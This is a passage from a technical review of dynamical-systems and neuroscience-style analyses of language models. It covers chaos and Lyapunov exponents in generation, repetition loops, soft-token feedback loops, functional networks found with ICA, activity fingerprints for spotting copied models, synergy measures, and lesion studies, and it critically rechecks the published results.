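$$d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

For a rule $u_{t+1} = F(u_t)$ with derivative matrix $DF$, Farid gives the version for a finite number of steps $K$:

$$\Lambda_K = \frac1K\,\log\,\sigma_{\max}\big(DF(u_{K-1})\cdots DF(u_0)\big)$$

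Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the matrix product stretches any vector. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 140 steps. Along the sentiment network's line, the exponent is about −0.001 per token.

A chaotic system has a positive exponent, and its states stay within a bounded region without ever settling into a repeating cycle. The rule $u \to 2u$ has an exponent of 0.69 but isn't chaotic, because its states grow without bound.

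### Why token generation doesn't fit the definition

In ordinary generation, only the chosen token feeds back into the model. Suppose an experimenter slightly alters the vectors of a prompt and compares the result with an unaltered run, using greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token) in both. As long as the two runs pick the same tokens, they receive identical new inputs and differ only because they attend to slightly different prompt vectors. Attention carries this difference only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how much it can grow, however long the text gets. Averaged over more and more tokens, this limited growth gives a Lyapunov exponent of zero or less.

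At some position, two candidate tokens may have such close scores that the alteration changes which one is chosen. The runs then continue with different texts, and the distance between their activations jumps to a level typical of two different texts. No derivative describes this jump, because a small enough alteration doesn't change the chosen token. The derivative of the token choice is therefore zero, except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist.

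A fixed context window rules out chaos in the strict sense. If the next token depends only on the last 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 has at most $50{,}257^{1024}$ possible states, or about $10^{4814}$, so greedy decoding must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything that followed it. This bound is too large to help predict when the repetition will start. The argument also fails if the context keeps growing, because then no state ever recurs.

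### Perturbed prompts in "Chaos in reason"

Jaca and colleagues ran this experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. They added random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's input vectors and compared the resulting runs, mainly by the cosine distance between their final-layer activations over a sliding window of 16 tokens. They also tried several measures that compare whole stretches of a trajectory and repeated the analysis on sentence embeddings of the generated text.

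About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and the distance between them sometimes shrank, giving a negative exponent. Then they chose different tokens, and the distance rose quickly until it levelled off. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of a global exponent, and instead propose measuring sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first difference.

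They nevertheless call the combination of divergence and bounded activations a hallmark of chaos. But any program that picks words by comparing scores would show both, since two different texts produce different activations and cosine distance can't exceed 2.

Measuring how the first-difference time depends on the size of the perturbation would be more informative. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, a perturbation ten times smaller needs only 23 more tokens to grow to the same size. If the perturbation instead stays about the same size until a near-tie occurs, the wait is about ten times longer for a perturbation ten times smaller, because sufficiently close ties are about ten times rarer. The perturbations in the generation runs varied by only a factor of two, too narrow a range to distinguish the two cases clearly. They were also no larger than the rounding steps of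 the 16-bit arithmetic for values between 0.5 and 1, so rounding may have influenced the results.

Another experiment limited how far back the model could attend:

| Attention window | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One token | The runs never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large enough to keep the prompt in view | They diverged after a delay |

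Jaca and colleagues take this as evidence that attention carries the growing perturbation. It must, because the perturbation can reach later positions only through attention. But the intermediate case is evidence against chaos. The perturbation vanished once identical tokens had filled the window and the altered prompt had dropped out of it, whereas in a chaotic system the difference would have survived in the state and kept growing.

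Jaca and colleagues also report that final-layer trajectories have a low correlation dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions a path fills. The estimate is based on how many pairs of points lie within a given distance of each other. Their formula includes pairs from neighbouring positions, which tend to be close simply because activations change gradually, and this can make the estimate too low. The usual remedy is to leave out pairs less than a few dozen tokens apart. They treat the dimension as a sign of structure, not as a precise value.

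### Repetition loops and how a model leaves them

Farid's generation experiments, in the paper on the three clocks, study repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over. They don't measure how nearby runs separate. The paper states that the exponent for generation "has not been measured for language models" and lists it as an open problem.

Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, with a median period of 22 or 23 tokens. The next question was how easily random sampling would break the loop. At temperature $T$, the model picks tokens with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is a token's score (its logit). If the repeated token leads its only serious competitor by a gap $\Delta$, the probability of leaving the loop at that step is

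$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}} \approx e^{-\Delta/T} \quad\text{for small } T$$

Chemists use the same formula for reactions that have to overcome an energy barrier, and Farid calls the gap a barrier too. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, one competitor with these gaps would have a 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% chance of ending the loop, respectively.

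The gap levels off at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2, so a model sampling at any temperature above zero would eventually leave every such loop, though perhaps not before the text ends. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of lasting one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and of lasting 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

Farid then tried to break loops by raising the temperature whenever one began. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Farid argues that the repetition persists because the loop is stored in the context, while raising the temperature changes only how randomly the next token is chosen.

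These results show that loops are hard to leave by chance. An attractor also has to draw in nearby states, which Farid did not test directly. One could test this by replacing a single token in an established loop, continuing with greedy decoding and counting how often the same loop returns.

### Chaos when the feedback is continuous

Some newer inference methods feed back a mixture of tokens instead of one chosen token. A small change in the probabilities then changes the next input slightly, and the Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version of this loop, mostly in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The prompt stays fixed, and one vector $x$ follows it. The model computes the probabilities of the next token, averages all token vectors with those probabilities as weights, and puts the result in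 place of $x$:

$$F(x) = E^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big)$$

Each row of $E$ is the vector of one token. The context doesn't grow, so the 896 numbers in $x$ are the complete state. The derivative splits into parts that explain when chaos can occur:

$$DF = \frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of the network's final vector with respect to its input, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's own probabilities. At very high temperatures, $1/T$ is so small that all states converge to one fixed point. At very low temperatures, one token has nearly all the probability, so $\Sigma_p$ is close to zero, except near ties. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a single-token window, which must eventually repeat because it has finitely many states. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only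 at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

Jones estimated the exponent by running a second copy $10^{-6}$ away from the first, measuring the change in distance after one step, resetting the distance to $10^{-6}$ and averaging the logarithm of the growth over 300 steps. A run counted as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. In one grid of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings met this criterion. Of 192 chaotic settings drawn at random, 143 did not settle into a cycle within 100,000 steps. A real exponent shouldn't depend on the starting distance, so Jones also compared several distances. This check helps catch rounding errors, which had produced false positive exponents in some early runs.

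In one loop, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps while the exponent was 0.091 per step. This is 0.64 per cycle, so a small difference between two copies nearly doubled each time the text repeated. The probability of the last token in the cycle varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254, but that token always remained the most probable. On the same line of settings, 65 of 182 chaotic runs produced exactly repeating text. Repeating text is therefore not evidence of a repeating state in a loop with continuous feedback.

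Jones also used interval arithmetic, which keeps strict bounds on every rounding error, to prove that some orbits are attractors. One is a cycle of eight steps. At another setting, cycles of two and three steps are both attractors, so the text the model ends up repeating depends on where the loop starts. The proofs guarantee a return to each cycle only from points extremely close to it, although ordinary simulations reached the cycles from much further away.

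The exponent also predicted sensitivity to rounding. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the software grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding. In the chaotic group, 173 of 192 runs ended up with different most probable tokens, compared with 7 of 192 in the periodic group.

Jaca and colleagues also found that attention and the MLPs can stretch some perturbation in every layer, and offer this as a mechanism for chaos. In Jones's loop, the average logarithm of the largest possible stretch per step was 2.98 for chaotic runs and still 2.57 for periodic ones. Strong stretching at each step doesn't imply that differences grow over many steps, because a perturbation usually leaves one step in a direction that the next step stretches much less.

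The findings don't carry over to ordinary generation, where the context grows and the model feeds back single tokens. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic than on the other prompts. After adjusting for the problems' difficulty, it was 0.15 points more accurate on the chaotic prompts, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

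### Models that reason in hidden vectors

COCONUT and CODI are training methods that let a model reason without writing words. A COCONUT model feeds its last hidden vector back as the next input, and a CODI model first passes the vector through a small trained network. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2-small models trained with each method on 8,792 school mathematics problems. Each model took six hidden steps $z_1, \dots, z_6$ before answering.

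To measure stability without rerunning the models, they compared the lengths of successive steps:

$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}$$

They call this Lyapunov sensitivity and describe it as a surrogate, but it follows only one trajectory, so it doesn't measure how two separate. Its average over a run is the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length to the first's, divided by the number of ratios averaged, because the intermediate steps cancel. Any system whose steps neither die out nor grow without limit would therefore score close to zero in the long run. This includes the rule $u \to 4u(1-u)$, a standard example of chaos with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.69.

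The sensitivity was negative throughout for CODI and had a sharp positive peak at the third step for COCONUT. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI is a stable attractor and COCONUT an unstable, expanding system. However, they also report that COCONUT moved unusually little from the second vector to the third. A normal step after a short one gives a large ratio, so the peak may reflect a single short step. Six steps are also too few to show where a trajectory would settle.

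Duraipandian and colleagues came closer to measuring an exponent in a second test. They added random noise to the input vectors, reran the models and measured how far each step was from the undisturbed trajectory. The results are for versions of both models with extra training that ties each hidden step to a written one. Relative to the size of the vectors, the disturbance was larger in COCONUT, which they attribute to its smaller vectors. At low and moderate noise, the disturbance was larger for problems the model got wrong. To estimate an exponent, one would disturb a single fed-back vector very slightly and measure how the disturbance grows over many more steps.

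### When the word attractor fits

Whether a system has an attractor is a question one can test, and a cluster in a plot is not enough. Activations at the end of many answers may gather in one place simply because every answer ends with the same marker token. A claim should pass three checks:

1. The recorded quantity is a state, so that together with any new input it determines the next value.
2. The proposed attractor maps to itself. A state placed on it stays on it, up to a small error that the analyst reports.
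3. States pushed off it in several directions come back while the system runs with its normal feedback.

| System | State | Do nearby states return? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent sentiment network | Hidden vector | Yes, to the line within about 10 words |
| Soft-token loop | The vector fed back | Yes, with proofs for three cycles |
| Repetition loop in GPT-2 | All tokens so far | Untested, though loops are hard to leave by chance |
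| COCONUT and CODI | The prompt and all hidden vectors so far | Unknown after six steps |
| One transformer layer reading a given text | None within the layer | The question doesn't apply |

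## Synchrony and shared information between units

Coupling measures identify units whose activity rises and falls together, whereas fitting a rule to successive vectors or searching for fixed points treats a layer's activity as a single state. Brain researchers have used coupling measures for decades to group regions into networks, and three lines of work now apply them to language models. All three must account for the fact that units reading the same token can move together without exchanging any information.

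### Correlation and common input

The simplest measure of synchrony is the correlation between two units over token positions. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) computes it for every pair of neurons in a layer (294,528 pairs for a layer of 768) while the model reads a text, then trains a probe to estimate from these correlations how well the model predicts that text. A repetitive text is easy to predict and also makes many units repeat their activity together, so a successful probe doesn't show that the correlations help the model.

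Common input is the main problem in inferring influence from correlation. If two attention heads both write long vectors into the residual stream at digits and short ones at commas, the lengths of their outputs will be correlated even if neither head affects the other. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other at the same token, because they work in parallel.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, call this shared input the dominant artefact when applying the method to transformers. They reduce each head to one number per token, the length (norm) of the vector it writes. Before correlating two heads, they regress out the length of the residual-stream vector from each, much as fMRI researchers remove the global signal. This corrects for only one property of the token, so two heads that respond to digits would still be correlated if digits had residual vectors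 of ordinary length. Subtracting each head's average over all occurrences of the same token would be a stricter correction.

A test on Llama 3.1 8B used the fact that the model's 1,024 heads are arranged in groups of four, with the heads in each group sharing keys and values. Over about 50,000 tokens, the average size of the corrected correlation was 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between groups in the same layer. An algorithm that sorts heads into communities put 79.5% of heads with the majority of their group, compared with 68.5% after shuffling. Heads that share values write mixtures of the same vectors, so some of this similarity is built in. The result is most useful as a check that the method can detect a known structure.

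### Functional networks from independent components

Pairwise correlations don't say which units form a group. For that, fMRI researchers use independent component analysis (ICA), which treats a recording as a mixture of a few independent signals:

$$X \approx SA$$

Independent component analysis (ICA) factors the activations as $X = SA$, where $X$ has one row per token and one column per unit. Each column of $S$ is the time course of one component, and the matching row of $A$ gives its strength in every unit. Principal component analysis may find directions that combine unrelated signals. ICA tries to separate them by searching for the directions along which the activations have the least bell-shaped distribution, because a mixture of independent signals tends to have a more bell-shaped distribution than the signals themselves.

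Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B:

1. Record the output of every MLP at every token. In GPT-2 this gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 values per token.
2. Subtract each unit's mean and whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling them so that the retained dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Call the result $z$.
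3. Start with a direction $w$ of length 1 and repeatedly replace it with $\mathbb{E}[z\,g(w^{\mathsf T}z)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w^{\mathsf T}z)]\,w$, rescaled to length 1. The function $g$ can be a hyperbolic tangent. Stop when $w$ no longer changes.
4. Find the other components in the same way, keeping their directions perpendicular in the whitened space.
5. Translate each component back into strengths over the original units and keep only the units above a threshold. They form a "functional network".

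The word "neuron" is misleading here because the 9,216 values are what the MLPs add to the residual stream, not the activations of the 36,864 neurons inside them. The networks therefore depend on the stream's arbitrary axes.

To test whether networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts pooled together, then ten networks from each of another 100 texts. Two networks matched if their shared units made up more than 20% of the distinct units across both, so two networks of 30 units each had to share at least 11. Two random sets of 30 units from GPT-2 would share about 0.1 units on average, so matches are far above chance.

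| Model | Most matches with one template, out of 1,000 networks |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 208 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 8 |

The matches almost disappear in the largest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That is possible, but the evidence for recurring networks in ChatGLM3 is weak.

### What removing the networks does

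Liu and colleagues then switched off the units in the networks. In a GPT-2 trained to sort news articles by topic, switching off one network of 36 units lowered accuracy from 86% to 57%, while switching off another of 57 units lowered it only to 84%. The table shows GPT-2's scores, in percent, on several tasks when all ten networks were off, which affected fewer than 2% of the units.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% of units off | Ten networks off |
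| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| Acceptable grammar (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

The selected units clearly matter far more than random ones, but it's less clear that they matter as networks. ICA favours signals whose values are far from normally distributed, such as a unit with a massive activation at one token and small values elsewhere. The procedure centres and whitens the data but doesn't remove such spikes. Some of the networks may therefore consist of the few units that carry massive activations, and switching those off could disturb attention throughout the model. A fair comparison would switch off the same number of units, chosen for having the largest variance.

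The larger models failed completely. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 84% to 0% on sentiment, where guessing gives about 50%, so it had stopped producing usable answers. Removing a network that served one function should impair performance on some tasks but not others.

In the opposite experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only the units in the networks and increased the number of components to as many as 512. GPT-2 regained its full accuracy on sentiment with 1,357 of 9,216 units, or 15%. They conclude that about 10% of units are enough for acceptable performance, but the two larger models' CoLA scores don't support this. Both models scored exactly 69.13% at each of the four settings from 64 to 512 components, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every sentence.

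*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, used the method to shrink models. This time the group z-scored the activations of the neurons inside each MLP and analysed them one layer at a time. They combined the networks found in many batches of 40 texts and deleted neurons that belonged to none. With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, perplexity rose from 11.3 to 16.4, compared with 16.7 for FLAP, which scores each unit separately by how much it fluctuates. Adding the same correction term to both methods gave 15.8 and 16.3 respectively. Other methods did much worse. The small lead over FLAP suggests that grouping neurons into networks adds little to scoring them one by one.

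### Network activity as a fingerprint

The networks' time courses can also help detect copied models, regardless of what the networks do. If a company copies another's model and disguises the weights, the copy's activity should still rise and fall at the same words as the original's. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) extract 64 networks from each of two models reading the same ten texts. For every pair of networks, one from each model, they compute the rank correlation of the time courses and average it over the texts. The highest of these 4,096 averages is the similarity score for the two models.

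| Models compared | Relation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Further training | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat and Llemma 7B | Same base, 700 billion further tokens | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B | Same base, 370 million further tokens | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat and four versions with half the parameters removed | Pruning | 0.50–0.95 |
| Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B | Same weights with added layers | 0.57 |
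| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | Same family, different sizes | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B | Different families | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and ChatGLM3 6B | Different families | 0.17 |

An older method that compares whole representations gave 0.79 for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which are unrelated, and 0.32 for Mistral and Solar, which share weights. The fingerprint ranks these pairs correctly, but its overall margin is narrow. Its lowest score within a family is 0.46, and its highest between families is 0.38.

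Unrelated models score above zero partly because they read the same text, and any two models will have some units that react to full stops or numbers. Taking the largest of 4,096 values also raises the score. If chance correlations had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each text, the highest of the 4,096 averages over ten texts would be about 0.11. Different tokenisers lower the score, because two models that split a text differently have series that don't line up. Part of the gap between families may therefore reflect their tokenisers. The score for the two Qwen sizes also suggests that similar training can raise the score without any copying of weights.

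### Redundancy and synergy

Correlation measures what two units have in common. It says nothing about information that neither unit carries alone. Partial information decomposition covers both cases, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the definitions. Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For two sources and a target $Y$, the decomposition is

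$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundancy is information about $Y$ that either source, $X_1$ or $X_2$, provides alone. Each source may also have unique information, which the other lacks, and synergy is information available only from the two together. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both copies of a fair coin toss $Y$, there is one bit of redundancy and no synergy. If they are two independent fair tosses and $Y$ records whether they match, there is one bit of synergy, because neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$ but together they determine it.

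We also know that $I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the four. A common choice is the minimum mutual information:

$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

An older measure, $I_{\min}$, takes the smaller contribution separately for each value of the target and then averages the results. Many other definitions exist, and some of the properties people want from them are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is best for every purpose.

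Integrated information decomposition extends the idea to time. It splits the information that two units at one step carry about the same two units at the next step,

$$I\big(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}\big)$$

into 16 parts, one for each combination of a type of information before and a type after. Redundancy that remains redundancy and synergy that remains synergy are the two parts that matter here.

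### The synergistic core

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) follows a study of the human brain that found mostly redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions that combine information. The researchers had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families write 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to requests for stories. They represented each attention head as a series of 100 values, the norm of its output at each token. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert modules instead of heads.

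They estimated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads, then averaged each measure over all pairs that include a given head. They ranked the heads by each average and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In all of the models, heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic and those in early and late layers were relatively redundant.

Early checkpoints of Pythia-1B served as an untrained control. The pattern was absent at the first training steps and emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

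To test whether the synergistic heads matter, they also removed heads in order from most to least synergistic. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than removing heads in random order. Both versions of the model received the same text, so differences in wording can't explain the result. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads and least when they added it to the most redundant heads. Neither comparison separates the effect of synergy from that of depth, because the synergistic heads are mostly in middle layers. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

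The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads, with five runs per condition. Under reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half (by about 1.4 between-run standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0). Under supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using ten school mathematics problems. In Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the synergistic region began before the middle of the network. When they recorded only the MLP outputs, synergy rose gradually towards the later middle layers, and the clear peak appeared when they added the attention outputs. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the most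 synergistic heads first again did the most damage.

### How persistence can pass for synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for $I_{\min}$ as their redundancy measure, but Riedl and Rosas say that the study used minimum mutual information. Rosas is an author of both papers. Zhang and colleagues used minimum mutual information. The choice matters because, as Riedl and Rosas point out, minimum mutual information can give nonzero redundancy for unrelated sources.

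If the target is the pair of results from two independent coin tosses, each toss provides one bit about it, so taking the minimum as the redundancy gives one bit. The total is two bits, which leaves no unique information and one bit of synergy. $I_{\min}$ gives the same answer. However, neither toss carries any information about the other, and nothing has combined them.

The version over time has the same problem. Suppose the norms of two heads each have a correlation of $r$ with their own previous value. Suppose also that they have a correlation of $c$ with each other at the same token and $cr$ from one token to the next. For bell-shaped values, minimum mutual information then gives

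$$\text{persistent redundancy} = -\tfrac12\ln(1-c^2r^2)$$

$$\text{persistent synergy} = -\ln(1-r^2) + \tfrac12\ln(1-c^2r^2)$$

| Correlation with own previous value | Correlation between heads | Persistent redundancy (nats) | Persistent synergy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Two unrelated heads get a high synergy score if their norms change slowly. Input that both heads receive from the token increases redundancy and lowers synergy. Zhang and colleagues classify heads by synergy minus redundancy, which equals twice the gap between the information a head's norm carries about its own next value and the information it carries about the other head's. A head therefore looks synergistic when its norm changes slowly and few other heads' norms rise and fall with it.

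Middle layers may well contain many heads that each have their own slowly changing signal. Early heads depend strongly on the current token, so many of them should react together, while deeper activations stay correlated for longer. Training changes both properties, so the Pythia result doesn't rule out this explanation. The damage from removing these heads doesn't rule it out either, because a head with its own slowly changing signal could be important without combining information with another head.

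Phase-randomising each head's series with independent angles would test whether persistence explains the high synergy scores in middle layers. The randomisation breaks any relation between heads, so if middle layers still scored highest, the pattern would come from persistence. Li and colleagues use this kind of surrogate for their correlations.

The norm also discards the direction of a head's output, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis leaves out the MLPs. It also covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss information that appears only when three or more heads are considered together. Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition becomes intractable with about six or more sources.

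### An index of integration and metastability

Ugail and Howard combined two measures from research on consciousness into one index. They ran GPT-2-medium 15 times in each of five conditions, with 256 generated tokens and 128 units per run.

The part they call integration comes from detrended fluctuation analysis, which estimates how slowly correlations fade:

1. Subtract the unit's mean and compute the running sum of its values.
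2. Cut the running sum into windows of $s$ tokens, here 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Fit a straight line in each window and compute the typical size of the deviations from it, $F(s)$.
4. Plot $\log F(s)$ against $\log s$. The slope is the exponent $H$.

In long windows, independent values give a slope of 0.5, and correlations that fade very slowly give more. Ugail and Howard averaged $H$ over the units and converted it to a score that peaks at 0.7, a value typical of the waking brain:

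$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left[-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right]$$

The second part, metastability, measures how much synchrony varies. They filtered each series to keep 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, which are periods of about 7 to 20 tokens. At every token they computed each unit's phase $\theta_i$, its place within the current cycle. The Kuramoto order parameter measures how well the $C = 128$ phases agree:

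$$R(t) = \left|\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|$$

$R(t)$ is 1 if all phases coincide and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. Metastability $M$ is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over the run. The index is the average of $H_{\text{eff}}$ and $M$ after z-scoring both over all 75 runs.

| Condition | $H$ | $H_{\text{eff}}$ | $M$ | Index ± standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
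| Complex prompts | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Very random sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

Ugail and Howard conclude that the index distinguishes modes of operation. They say that complex prompts produce flexible coordination between units and that repetition produces rigid phase relationships.

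### Checking the index

The checks below are new calculations from the published figures, not part of Ugail and Howard's analysis. They start with the value each measure would have if the units were independent.

For $C$ independent random phases, $R$ has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi/4}{C}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.215}{128}} = 0.041$$

Metastability $M$ is between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions, the same level as for 128 unrelated units. If repetition locked the phases together rigidly, $R$ would hardly vary and $M$ would be close to zero.

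The differences between conditions are also too small to interpret. A band 0.1 cycles per token wide leaves only about 26 independent values of $R$ in 256 tokens, so $M$ should vary by about 0.006 from run to run. The average of 15 runs has a standard error of 0.0015, so a difference of 0.002 between two conditions is about one standard error of the difference. Ugail and Howard attribute the low index for repetition mainly to lower metastability, but with this much variation between runs, metastability would account for only about 0.2 of the 0.99 difference in the index between repetition and complex prompts.

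The reference value for $H$ needs correcting too. For independent values, a window of $s$ tokens gives an expected squared deviation proportional to

$$F^2(s) \propto \frac{s^2-4}{15\,s}$$

The −4 matters in short windows, raising the slope from 0.5 to about 0.57 for windows of 4 to 32 tokens. The measured values of 0.67 to 0.72 are still higher, so the activations are correlated, but short-range correlation is enough to explain these values. A series whose correlation is multiplied by 0.2 with each token gives a slope of 0.67, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.73. In both cases, the correlation is almost gone after four tokens.

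The conversion to $H_{\text{eff}}$ also lowers the score of conditions whose runs differ from one another, even when their average $H$ is close to the target of 0.7. Repetition's average $H$ of 0.672 would score 0.98, but its average score is 0.891, so individual runs must have been much further from 0.7, some possibly above it.

The published statistics are inconsistent. The $t$ value of a comparison is the difference between two means divided by their combined standard error, so readers can recompute it from the table of results. The last row gives the test for any difference among the five conditions.

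| Comparison | Statistic reported | Statistic from the means and errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex prompts and random sampling | $t$ = 4.98 | 6.1 |
| Complex prompts and repetition | $t$ = 2.48 | 7.9 |
| Complex prompts and removed heads | $t$ = 1.66 | 2.1 |
| Complex prompts and noisy weights | $t$ = 1.60 | 2.0 |
| All five conditions | $F$ = 3.75 | 22.6 |

The largest discrepancy is for repetition, the condition furthest from complex prompts. The reported value for that comparison isn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the values in the table make it the clearest result in the study.

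The definition of the index gives a hint about whether the standard errors or the reported $F$ is wrong. Because both components are z-scored, the variance of the index over all runs must equal $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the components. The means and standard errors in the table imply $\rho = -0.57$, while the reported $F$ implies about 0.36. A positive value seems more plausible, since both components are lower for repetition than for complex prompts. The standard errors may therefore be too small, but the published spread of the individual runs roughly agrees with them. Only the raw values for each run could settle which is wrong.

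Ugail and Howard acknowledge several limits. They chose the frequency band empirically and recommend repeating the analysis with others. They also chose the target of 0.7, its tolerance and the equal weights without calibrating them for transformers. The index is relative to the conditions in the study, so a value of 0.4 has no meaning elsewhere. It doesn't measure consciousness, and its relation to task performance is untested. They also point out that their conditions differ in vocabulary, randomness and repetitiveness, so the results can't be attributed to reasoning itself. In the recorded layers, even the damaged models differed from the intact one only through the text they wrote.

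## Testing a pattern by intervention

The easiest way to judge whether synchrony, curvature and the other measures so far reveal how a system works is to test them on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip and compared the results with the chip's known design.

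### Five analyses of a known chip

The chip, the MOS 6502, powered early home computers and an Atari games console. The simulation tracks all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated each game as a behaviour. The chip works the same way in all three games. It fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder turns it into signals, and these signals make other modules store, move or add numbers.

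The lesion study forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, while 1,560 lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) These results justify inferring that a game needed a given transistor, but it would be wrong to call any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only one game happened to need. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but still doesn't know how the computer works.

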